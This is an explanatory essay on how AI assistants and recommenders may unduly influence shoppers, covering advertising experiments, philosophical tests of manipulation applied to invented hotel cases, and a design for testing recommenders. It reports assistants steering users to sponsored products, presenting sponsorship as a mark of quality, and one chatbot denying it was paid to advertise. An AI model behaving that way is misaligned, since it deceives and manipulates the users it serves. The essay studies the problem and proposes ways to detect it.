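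### What "Sponsored" labels change

Labels are the usual way to warn people about advertising. In the book experiments, 55.5% of choices were sponsored with labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues found that this 5.7-point difference was not significant, but their standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 12 points lower to 1 point higher, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Together, the labels and warning may have had a modest effect, but the share of sponsored choices remained far above the 26.8% in the chat placement group.

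The comparison has other weaknesses. The labelled and unlabelled groups came from separate experiments about two weeks apart, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. The labels always appeared with the warning, so their effects can't be separated. No group saw labelled books with neutral descriptions, though a label might work better when the assistant isn't trying to persuade people.

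The assistants promoted the books in much the same way with or without sponsorship labels. Some used the label in their pitch, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a less prominent label. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and personality from their messages, picked a product at random from ten that fitted the topic, and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants used it for tasks such as planning meals, without knowing that the study was about advertising. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

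About half of the people with the link didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked it. More people asked the chatbot itself to remove the advertisements or explain why they had appeared. This didn't always help. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues quote a participant who asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and complained that it "said no".

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, labels did affect what people thought of the chatbot. Participants considered it more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none, especially when it ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models. With labels, people trusted it less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. Each combination of model and label had only about 30 participants, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

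The two sets of results, one on opinions and the other on choices, are compatible because people can think less of an assistant and still take its advice. Greubel and colleagues also presented their chatbot to some participants as belonging to a bank with a financial interest in the decision, and it influenced them about as much as the neutral version influenced others. The readers choosing between Murakami novels knew that their assistant served a seller, and it still had a large effect on their choices.

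One possible reason is that a label identifies the sponsored book but doesn't correct what the assistant has said about the others. A reader who sees the label may discount the praise for that book. But if the assistant has also warned that a rival novel is slow, nothing on the screen indicates that the warning might be one-sided. The reader would need to check another source to compensate.

### Trust and price

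People can distrust an assistant and still spend more when they use it. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

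People who used the chatbots spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over €1 on average. The products' Amazon ratings were about the same in every group, and Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving value. But ratings are a rough measure of quality. A reviewer may give five stars to a €6 T-shirt because it was cheap, so a €12 shirt with the same rating could be better made.

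The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to sell expensive clothes, so higher spending alone isn't evidence of a sponsor. Zac and Gal found that chatbots tend to recommend well-known brands, which often cost more, while Amazon's search favours bestsellers. The customised ChatGPT also used slightly more positive and emotional language. It asked one shopper who wanted a black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium". Because the chatbots changed both the products people saw and the words that described them, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

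The book experiments provide no evidence about price. Participants weren't spending money, and because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were no more expensive than others on average. A real sponsor might pay most to promote its most profitable products. Greubel and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which commercial incentives led some models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict of interest.

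Zac and Gal's participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found the task harder with them, but in the book experiments, people who used an assistant were more satisfied than people who used search. The tasks may explain the difference. The book assistant showed its recommendations inside the shop, while the clothes shoppers had to turn a chatbot's advice into a purchase on Amazon. Satisfaction is also different from trust, and the readers who talked to an assistant were no more confident than the search group that their book would suit them. Tang and colleagues compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so we can't tell from their results whether people trust a chatbot more or less than a search page.

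### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has carried advertising since 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began a test in the United States. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, advertising was available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In 2024, Tang and colleagues reported that two other chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe, were already using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements.

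According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan can see advertisements, usually below an answer and with a label. Subscribers to more expensive plans don't see them, and people on the Free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages. OpenAI says it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about sensitive topics such as health or politics.

ChatGPT's advertisements are personalised in most places, but users can switch personalisation off, and OpenAI did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The system always uses the current conversation to select advertisements. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, stored memories about the person and their responses to earlier advertisements. When several advertisements are eligible, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which appears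 first. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language-model system infers what people want over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions.

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". It says that separate systems handle answers and advertisements, that advertisers can't change or rank the answers, and that ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it.

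If OpenAI keeps this promise, the advertisements are closer to labelled placement than to the persuasion in the book experiments, and the 61.2% figure can't be used to estimate their effect. An advertisement could still benefit from the answer above it, because the system can consider ChatGPT's replies when choosing which advertisement to show. For example, ChatGPT could independently tell Nora that a central hotel would suit her, which would prepare her for an advertisement for one immediately afterwards.

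A March update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the advertisements had no impact on the company's measures of consumer trust, but gives no figures. This doesn't contradict the loss of trust that Tang and colleagues found, because their chatbot put the products inside its answers.

Shops have a commercial reason to steer people even without outside advertisers. The University at Buffalo (2026) notes that the software company Salesforce promotes AI agents that can "effortlessly upsell", and that Mastercard reports 15% to 20% higher conversion rates for its assistant, Shopping Muse, than for traditional search. A higher conversion rate means that more people bought something, which may be because they found what they wanted more easily or because the assistant persuaded them to buy.

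OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people talk to a business's own agent after clicking its advertisement (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). A hotel's agent could ask Nora what she wants from her trip, describe its rooms to match and answer her doubts about the noise. Unlike most participants in the book experiments, she would know that the agent had a sponsor. But the participants who got investment advice from a bank's chatbot also knew about the bank's interest, and they followed the advice about as often as people who used the neutral version.

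## Where legitimate personalisation ends

A poster, a notice that only two rooms are left and a hotel's own chat agent can all change what people choose, but that alone doesn't make them objectionable. Influence on a choice is undue when the person could reject that influence on good grounds. Researchers disagree about what counts as good grounds. Most of their tests are definitions of manipulation, each with a different limit on acceptable influence.

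### Four cases from Porto

Four invented cases make the tests easier to compare. Everything the travel site says in them is true.

In the quiet-room case, Nora has told the site that she sleeps badly in noisy rooms. Because of this, the text under the Garden mentions that the hotel is quiet at night.

In the central-hotel case, the site tells Nora that the Old Town is close to everything she wants to see, but doesn't mention the street noise. Nobody decided to hide the noise. The site's software tested the message with and without a mention of it, and kept the version that sold more rooms.

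In the last-rooms case, Paul reads that the Station has only two rooms left. The designers set up the software to find the kind of message each customer is least able to resist, which for Paul is a message about scarcity. He would see the same message for any hotel that was nearly full.

In the walking case, Paul has arrived in Porto, and the site's app has data from his phone showing that he has walked little this month. It shows him walking routes first and puts tram routes one tap away. The designers wrote this rule because they think their customers should get more exercise. Paul never asked for help with that, and the app doesn't explain the change.

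### Influence and autonomy

Most objections to manipulation appeal to autonomy, which roughly means running your own life. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes two senses of the word. Descriptive autonomy concerns how people actually make decisions, and normative autonomy is their right to be treated as capable of making informed ones. If a site posts a misleading headline and an experienced user ignores it, the user has still decided autonomously, but the site has failed to respect that right.

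Philosophers also disagree about what makes a decision autonomous in the descriptive sense. Some say that people must act on motives they recognise as their own. Awkwardly, someone who fully embraces an addiction may then count as autonomous. Others say that people must respond to the reasons that really bear on the decision. But then it is hard to distinguish, without being arbitrary, causes that undermine autonomy from ordinary influences such as a friend's advice.

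Bonicalzi and colleagues draw on both views and worry that recommenders may manipulate or deceive people, reshape their identity, and weaken their knowledge and critical thinking. The worry about identity follows from the idea that people should act on their own motives, which a recommender may gradually change.

However, they reject the idea that all outside influence reduces autonomy. People's choices always depend partly on their surroundings, and a good suggestion can help someone who would otherwise face thousands of options. A recommender threatens autonomy when it overrides people's needs or bypasses their thinking. They suggest that people may notice this afterwards, when they realise they have spent hours on TikTok or bought garden tools they didn't need. Regret is only weak evidence of manipulation, though, because people also regret purchases that nobody pushed them into.

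There is a good case that recommenders influence people without generally manipulating them. Somebody has to decide which hotels appear first, just as a shopkeeper decides what goes in the window. Customers know they are being sold something, they can usually ignore a suggestion, and a relevant one benefits both them and the seller. Even a "bestseller" label, which appeals to people's habit of following others, gives them some evidence if it is true.

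Particular uses of a recommender can still be manipulative. People take a high rank as a sign that a hotel suits them, so a site misleads them if it secretly puts a hotel first because of the commission the site earns. A site may also manipulate people by waiting to offer them an expensive remedy until they are stressed or afraid. The tests are attempts to say what such uses have in common.

### Resistance and fit

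Deldjoo and colleagues count influence as manipulation if it is harder to resist than a nudge, and as exploitation if it doesn't fit the user's underlying preferences. They add that the line between helpful guidance and undue influence can be thin and depends on the context.

The quiet-room message is a nudge by this test. The central-hotel message is exploitation because it leads Nora towards a hotel where she will sleep badly, even though it is easy to resist, since she could read the reviews. The last-rooms message is manipulation even if the Station suits Paul, because the site chose that message for being hard for him to resist. The walking routes are a nudge if Paul would like to walk more, and exploitation if he has a sore knee or prefers trams.

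Andriella and colleagues use a related standard for robots. They define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers, rather than the user's considered interests. A researcher therefore can't identify manipulation just by detecting influence. By this standard, it matters whether the designers introduced the walking routes for Paul's health or to make people open the app more often.

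Both standards rely on the user's preferences or interests, which the recommender may have helped to form. Suppose Paul had no interest in budget hotels but came to like them after the site showed him little else for a year. Recommending the Station now fits his preferences, but only because the site changed them. A recommender could meet both standards by changing users until its recommendations suited them.

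One reply is to use the preferences people would have had without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate these, but point out that "without the recommender" could mean several things. The user might see random items, see the newest items first, use a competitor's recommender or use no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer, and choosing between them requires judging which influences are normal.

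The reply works well enough for some choices. Nora knew that she slept badly in noisy rooms long before she used the site, so it isn't circular to say that the Old Town doesn't suit her. The reply works less well for music or news, where someone may have formed most of their tastes on the same platform that now matches recommendations to those tastes.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their decision. Persuasion and coercion are both open, though coercion leaves someone only one reasonable option. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit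 people's emotions or habits without telling them anything false.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful because of how it affects people's decision-making, rather than the outcome. It can lead people towards goals they didn't choose, or make them act for reasons they wouldn't recognise as their own. It does some harm even when it helps them achieve their own goals. Someone who suddenly lost a bad habit because of a hidden influence might be happy about it but no longer understand their own behaviour. A large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify this harm.

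The quiet-room message is open and gives Nora a reason she can assess. Paul can see the last-rooms message but not that the site chose it because of his weakness, so this is manipulation. The walking routes resemble a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider that placement plausibly manipulative because it works through a bias that people don't notice. They contrast it with nutrition labels, which help people think about their choice. An app that told Paul how far he had walked and let him pick a route would be closer to a label.

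The central-hotel case is harder because nobody meant to hide the noise. But the company deliberately let its software keep whatever sold best, and Nora can't easily tell that it tested a fuller description. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the company's general aim is enough or somebody must intend to exploit a particular weakness.

The test can seem too strict. Users don't see most personalisation, so almost every recommender would fail if all hidden influence counted as manipulation. Nora, for example, doesn't know which of her past bookings moved the Garden up the list, or that Paul sees a different photograph of it.

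Susser and colleagues can reply that their definition also requires intent and the exploitation of a weakness. They do not object to an advertisement that gives a doctor's contact details to people visiting a health website. But they would consider it manipulation if a psychiatrist advertised to people who seemed depressed, and only at the times of day when those people were likely to feel worst. They also mention a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure or stressed. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

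This reply answers the charge, but it depends on what counts as a weakness. Susser and colleagues count people's tendency to follow others as one of the biases that manipulators can use. When Paul reads that three friends stayed at the Old Town, the line may exploit that bias, but it also gives him evidence about the hotel. A definition of manipulation needs some way to separate exploiting a bias from giving evidence.

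It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues list as possibilities how the system decides, how its developers trained it, and whether there is a system at all. Paul might know that an algorithm picks his messages but not that it has learned to pick ones that hurry him.

### Manipulation in plain sight

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that the hidden-influence test also misses some cases of manipulation. In one example, Zaire is an expert in online advertising who hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her even though they have hidden nothing from her.

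Klenk also objects that the test makes manipulation depend on what the victim notices. By this test, if Paul worked out why he got the last-rooms message, the site would no longer be manipulating him, although it had done the same thing. Klenk worries that this puts some of the responsibility on victims, and that governments would find it easier to educate the public than to regulate companies.

Susser and colleagues treat an attempt at hidden influence as failed manipulation if the target notices it, because people can take an influence into account once they know about it. Klenk says that they reject defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but they come closer to that definition than he allows. They write that the attempt to hide is what matters, and reserve only the phrase "succeeded in manipulating" for cases where the target doesn't notice.

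The claim that awareness restores control is more doubtful. In the experiment with the two Murakami novels, the assistant still swayed many of the people who noticed its steering. People may notice an influence without knowing how much to correct for it.

Carroll and colleagues defend covertness in another way, suggesting that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But Zaire doesn't fit either description. She hasn't accepted the advertisements, and they haven't taken away any of her options, as coercion would under the definition Carroll and colleagues cite.

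Treating a site's conduct and its effect on the user as separate questions resolves part of the disagreement. The two senses of autonomy in Bonicalzi and colleagues' account allow for this separation, since a site can fail to respect someone without controlling their decision. Klenk also distinguishes manipulative action from manipulated behaviour and says that his definition covers only the action. A rule for companies would naturally concern their conduct, while an experiment on users mainly measures the effect.

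### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative is to ask why someone chose a particular way of influencing another person. By his definition, an action is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. The influencer uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
2. The influencer doesn't care whether this method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

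Klenk first called this "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he changed the word to "indifference" because "carelessness" made people picture someone lazy, while many manipulators plan with great care.

Influence can be manipulative even when the user has a good reason to act on it. The shortage of rooms at the Station gives Paul a reason to hurry, but the site would have shown him something else if that had worked better. The central-hotel message is also manipulative, because the software kept it for the sales it produced. The ordering of the walking routes is manipulative too. The designers may have Paul's health in mind, but changing the order doesn't show him any reason to walk. Klenk makes a similar point about parents who get young children to do something without explaining why, and he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

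The quiet-room message is legitimate personalisation because the site chose it for its relevance to Nora. It would be manipulative if the software had chosen the same words only because they led to more bookings. Two sites could therefore show her identical pages, with only one of them acting manipulatively.

To apply the definition, Klenk asks what the designers would have done if their method had revealed no reasons. His example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends messages called "Mindful Moments". If the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. (The article says at this point that they are manipulative if the answer is "no", but that contradicts its own definition and is presumably a slip.)

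Calling software indifferent may seem odd, since software doesn't care about anything. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* avoids this problem by looking for influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. Similarly, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) asks what explains the choice of method. Software trained on sales keeps a message because it sells, which is enough to explain the choice even if nobody at the company has read the message.

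Klenk's definition is broad. Sellers rarely aim to show buyers their reasons, so much of ordinary commerce counts as manipulation, as does almost every recommender that learns only from clicks or sales. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means his definition alone isn't enough to determine where legitimate personalisation ends. It identifies which messages need further justification, such as a benefit to the user, but not what justification would be enough.

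Klenk's definition may also fail to count some one-sided messages as manipulation, since it mentions only reasons *for* what the influencer wants. Suppose a hotel guide loves the Old Town, sincerely wants to show Nora every reason to stay there and never thinks to mention the noise. The guide cares about revealing reasons in favour, so this isn't manipulation under the definition, although Nora still ends up badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers one-sidedness more directly. Its opening list of tactics for influencing someone after reasons have failed includes exaggerating an option's advantages and understating its disadvantages.

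### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions on which a definition of manipulation by AI systems could depend (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), but don't offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming causes and effects and checking whether a path from the system's action to its reward runs through the person. In the last-rooms case, the message makes Paul hurry, he books, and the booking counts as a reward. But if software trained on bookings wrote the quiet-room message, the same kind of path would run through Nora's belief that the Garden is quiet. This method can therefore show where manipulation might be rewarded, but it can't distinguish manipulation from good advice.

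Intent is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents, but learned systems may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a simpler definition, which requires that the system had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it.

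The software in the last-rooms case arguably meets all four conditions. It had other messages to choose from, it records bookings, it predicted that this message would make a booking more likely, and its training rewards bookings. In this limited sense, it intends to get Paul to book. That doesn't mean it intends to exploit a weakness, because it may represent Paul only as numbers that predict his responses.

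A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would also cover a system that, while still exploring, tries a harmful message once and never uses it again. Carroll and colleagues think this is too broad, since the system does it more or less by accident. They also insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, whatever the systems intend.

One definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Paul rates his stay at the Station hotel 6 out of 10. If he would otherwise have booked the Garden and rated it 8, the message harmed him. If he would have hesitated until only a worse hotel was left, and rated that 4, the message helped him. The site's operator rarely knows which is true. When a recommender changes political beliefs rather than hotel choices, people may not even agree on which outcome is better.

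Some researchers avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would also cover software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn. Such software is supposed to change what pupils believe about maths.

The central-hotel message raises concerns on all four dimensions if the noise keeps Nora awake. The last-rooms message raises concerns on three, and whether it does on the fourth depends on what Paul would have booked instead. The walking routes are partly covert, but the app follows a fixed rule and isn't optimising for a reward, and a few suggested routes are unlikely to hurt him.

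Carroll and colleagues give no rule for combining these results, so their framework can't settle a borderline case, but it does help show what a company could change. If the problem is the incentive, the company can change what the software learns from. If the problem is covertness, the company can explain the message, although the last-rooms message might still work on Paul after an explanation.

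### What the user would want on reflection

People sometimes want something and wish they didn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders conflict with such wishes by design, because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people wish they wanted. A click on a celebrity video looks the same whether the viewer is glad to enjoy such videos or is trying to give them up.

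In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about a preference a meta-preference. It can concern present tastes, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, or future ones. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. People also have preferences about what may change their tastes. This author might welcome a cookery course but object to an app that quietly removed every dish without mushrooms from the menu.

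These wishes create a problem for judging a recommender against what the person's life would be like without it. According to Ashton and Franklin, one proposed method estimates how people's tastes would change if they saw random recommendations, then penalises the system for causing other changes. A system trained this way might never help someone to like mushrooms, because random recipes wouldn't have done so. The method can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about which changes the person wants.

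Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could request users' consent before showing them something that would change their preferences, much as films carry ratings for their content. This would require the system to predict the change, which may be difficult. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who has watched one musical from the 1970s could then tell it not to recommend many more.

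They admit that their approach has a loophole. A recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their full approval. The problem of circular preferences would then recur with meta-preferences.

A partial defence is that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than other preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but probably won't change their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people at two points. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and, after their preferences change, ask whether they approve of the change.

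People asked before a system influences them may not know what they would come to enjoy, while people asked afterwards may approve because the system has changed them. Two answers that agree are better evidence than either one alone. Platforms may still be reluctant to ask, since many earn money from time that users would rather spend elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues also note that it could be wrong to respect some wishes, such as a wish for help to become more hateful.

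Ashton and Franklin focus mainly on changes in taste, but the same question applies to a single choice. Nora would probably approve of the quiet-room message and object to the central-hotel message once she heard the street noise. Paul might welcome a push if he knows he often hesitates too long, but he would be less likely to welcome a system that pushes him just as hard towards hotels he would hate.

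In the walking case, Paul may not want to become someone who walks more. Even if he does, he could reasonably object to a travel app deciding how it happens. Asking him only whether he "likes" the walking routes would miss that objection.

### Where the tests disagree

The table summarises how each test applies to the four cases.

| Test | Quiet room | Central hotel, noise left out | Last rooms | Walking routes |
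|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance and fit | Acceptable | Exploitation | Manipulation | Depends on whether Paul wants to walk more |
| Hidden influence | Acceptable | Unclear, as nobody meant to hide the noise | Manipulation | Plausibly manipulation, perhaps justified |
| Indifference to reasons | Acceptable | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, perhaps permissible |
| Four dimensions | Acceptable | Concerns on all four | Harm depends on the alternative | Partly covert, but probably harmless |
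| Approval on reflection | Acceptable | Nora would object | Paul would probably object | Depends on his view of both goal and method |

The tests differ most on the walking case because the influence may be good for Paul, but the method gives him no say. The influence can pass tests based on results or on his own wishes. It fails Klenk's test, and it also fails the hidden-influence test if the app exploits his tendency to take the first route he sees.

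Suppose Paul had switched on a setting labelled "Help me walk more, and don't tell me how." The routes would fit his preferences, and he would have accepted both the goal and the method. The hidden-influence test would be hard to apply, because he would know about the influence in general but not notice each instance. By Klenk's definition, the routes would still be manipulative, because their order would reveal no reasons. But Paul seems to have little reason to complain about that, since he asked for it, so Klenk has to rely on his point that manipulation can be permissible.

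The tests disagree about the central-hotel case because only some of them require intent. A company can test hundreds of descriptions and keep the ones that sell best without anyone knowing what the software has left out. If undue influence requires an intention to exploit a specific weakness, the company can avoid responsibility by not checking for omissions. This is a good reason to judge the selection process as well as the intentions of people at the company.

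### Shared questions and matters of judgement

Although the tests differ, they support asking whether the site would have shown the same message if the item had suited the person badly. In the quiet-room case, the site would have said something else if the Garden were noisy or if Nora slept through anything. In the last-rooms case, it would have shown Paul the same message whatever his tastes. Susceptibility targeting does badly on most of the tests and raises concerns under all of them because its message doesn't depend on how well the item suits the person.

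Another useful question is whether the user would object after learning how the site chose the message and what it left out. For Susser and colleagues, an objection could reveal that the influence depended on staying hidden. For Ashton and Franklin, it would show that the user hadn't agreed to the influence. An objection isn't conclusive, because people may dislike being influenced at all. A lack of objection may mean only that they have got used to it.

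How much a message may leave out is a matter of judgement. A line of text under a hotel listing has room for only one or two facts, so it is always one-sided to some degree. Leaving out the noise problem matters for Nora but hardly at all for someone who sleeps through anything. A reasonable standard would be to include any drawback that the site has good reason to think would change the user's decision, but the site would then have to use more of what it knows about that user.

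The tests also include no threshold for how hard an influence must be to resist before it becomes undue. Paul may find it easy to ignore a booking button at noon but much harder at eleven at night. If a site set its limits for the average customer, it would fail the people who most need protection, but to identify those people it would have to collect data about their weaknesses.

Even when a nudge is well meant, designers must decide whose wishes to follow. If nine in ten customers were glad that the app suggested walking routes and one in ten resented it, a setting would let each person choose, but the designers would still have to decide whether it was on or off by default. The case for off is stronger when people can't easily tell that the app has changed anything.

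## How to test a recommender for undue influence

An experiment can show whether a message works only on people who don't know what it leaves out, and whether it works just as well when the recommended hotel suits the user badly. Most competing definitions of manipulation give some weight to facts like these, but an experiment can't establish which influences people have good grounds to reject.

### Randomising each channel

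Suppose the travel site tests its own pages. For each participant, it picks four hotels and fixes their order and prices. It then randomly and independently selects which version of the interaction, the photographs and the explanations to show.

| Channel | Neutral | Tailored for relevance | Tailored for response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | No opening question | A question about the need the person ranked highest | The question that leads similar people to book most often |
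| Depiction | The front of each hotel | The feature the person said they cared about | The picture this person is most likely to click |
| Explanation | Two good points and two bad ones | The points, good or bad, that bear on the person's needs | The line most likely to make this person book |

The relevance versions use needs that people stated before the test, and the response versions use a model trained on clicks and bookings. Both should draw on the same real photographs and checked facts. Otherwise the test could not separate the effect of selecting facts from the effect of getting them wrong.

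Three versions in each of three channels make 27 combinations. Because the draws are independent, the site can use every participant to measure the effect of each channel (explanations, questions and photographs), averaging over the other two. The next table shows what each comparison isolates.

| Comparison within one channel | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Relevance minus neutral | Fitting the message to the person's stated needs |
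| Response minus relevance | Selecting for bookings instead of needs |
| Response minus the same messages shuffled among people | Matching the message to the person, rather than using messages that work on most people |
| Effect of response tailoring on well-suited hotels minus its effect on badly suited ones | Whether the message's power depends on how well the hotel fits |

The shuffled comparison needs an extra group in which each person gets the message the model chose for somebody else. The most direct test for susceptibility targeting is to compare bookings for well-suited and badly suited hotels. A relevant explanation should attract people to hotels that suit them and put them off the rest, whereas a message chosen only for its persuasiveness would raise bookings for both.

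This comparison requires estimating, before the test, which hotels suit each person. Balog and colleagues used people's past ratings to predict which films they would like, then chose the three films in each choice so that their predicted appeal differed as much as possible. They excluded anyone with fewer than 36 unseen films so that they could offer new films in all 12 choices. Their predictions only roughly matched what people picked, so a hotel test should also ask people what they need.

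Writing a neutral explanation takes care too. For each film, Balog and colleagues had workers extract points from ten favourable and ten unfavourable reviews, then removed vague points such as "excellent". Their balanced format treats every item alike, but it would make a hotel that nearly everybody likes seem worse than it is.

### What to measure

The choice people make right after seeing a message shows whether it had an effect. To test whether the effect depends on people not knowing something, the site can then show them full information and let them choose again, much as Bilgic and Mooney had people rate a book twice. For a hotel, full information would include the final price, the street noise, a fair sample of reviews and the site's commission. People may stick with their first choice to seem consistent, so a separate group should choose only after seeing everything.

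Clicks and bookings can't show whether a recommender has undue influence, because they go up whether a message informs people or misleads them. In *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe clicks and ratings as indirect measures of satisfaction. They list persuasion as a new problem for evaluation, since generated text can subtly promote products with high profit margins.

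Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness because they cover only the hotel each person booked. If Nora rates the Old Town 7 out of 10, her rating doesn't show that she might have given the Garden a 9. The site can partly solve this by averaging the ratings of everyone in each randomised group, whichever hotel they booked. If response tailoring sends people to worse hotels, the average should be lower in the group that received it. Ratings from the promoted hotel's guests alone wouldn't show this.

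Cancellations and returns help to show regret because the site records them for everyone, including people who ignore surveys. They miss people who regret a booking they can't cancel, and people whose tastes have changed to fit what they got.

It is also hard to measure whether people noticed the influence. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. A test therefore needs to ask the same question of people who saw neutral explanations. If 22% of people with tailored explanations say they were steered, and 15% of people with neutral ones say the same, only about seven percentage points can be due to the tailoring.

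The same paper suggests using how poorly people understand a system as a rough measure of how covert its influence is. The site could ask Paul to predict which message he would have seen if the Station had been nearly empty, or if he had been a different kind of customer. A correct prediction is better evidence of awareness than a general suspicion that the site wants to sell him something.

### A worked test

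In this invented example, two travel sites each test a response-tailored explanation for the Old Town. The table shows the share of people who choose the Old Town, first with only the explanation and then with full information.

| Site and stage | Neutral explanation | Tailored explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, first choice | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Site A, informed choice | 28% | 31% | +3 points |
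| Site B, first choice | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Site B, informed choice | 40% | 43% | +3 points |

At both sites, the tailored explanation raises acceptance by 12 points but informed choice by only 3. At site A, it is reasonable to suspect that 9 of every 12 extra bookings came from undue influence, because people who see the tailored explanation choose the Old Town 11 points more often than they do once they know more. With the neutral explanation, the excess is only 2 points.

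At site B, the tailored explanation is helpful. People who see the neutral explanation choose the Old Town ten points less often than they do when informed, and the tailored explanation cuts this shortfall to one point. Its effect shrinks after full information because the neutral group has then learned the same facts. The nine-point gap shows that full information removes most of the explanation's effect, but not whether the explanation was misleading. To find that out, the site has to compare each group's first choice with the same group's informed choice.

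Averages can hide mistakes that cancel out. If 15 people in every 100 drop the Old Town after learning more and 16 others switch to it, the total changes by only one percentage point, although 31 people changed their minds. The site should report how many people switch in each direction.

After people see full information, the remaining three points may be there because the explanation drew attention to a real advantage, or because people stuck with a choice it had already led them to make. Comparing these people with the group that sees everything before choosing helps to separate the two possibilities. Full information can also mislead people if it overwhelms them with complaints about noise that wouldn't bother them.

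### How many people the test needs

Suppose the site wants to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two shares. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which give $z$ values of 1.96 and 0.84. The result is

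$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}374.$$

With three versions of each channel, the test needs about 4,120 people, or 153 for each of the 27 combinations. Each person counts towards the test of all three channels. The shuffled group and the group that sees full information first would require more people, as would a stricter standard to account for the many comparisons.

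Testing whether the channels strengthen one another takes far more people. To detect whether a tailored photograph makes a tailored explanation five points more effective, the site would need roughly 25,000 participants, about six times as many as for measuring one channel's effect. This is because the estimate compares two differences, using four groups that each contain a ninth of the participants, whereas one channel's effect is the difference between two groups that each contain a third.

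With 1,374 people per group, the 12-point rise at site A has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The 3-point rise in informed choice has a margin of 3.4 points, so the true change could easily be zero. Detecting a real 3-point rise from 28% would take about 3,600 people per group.

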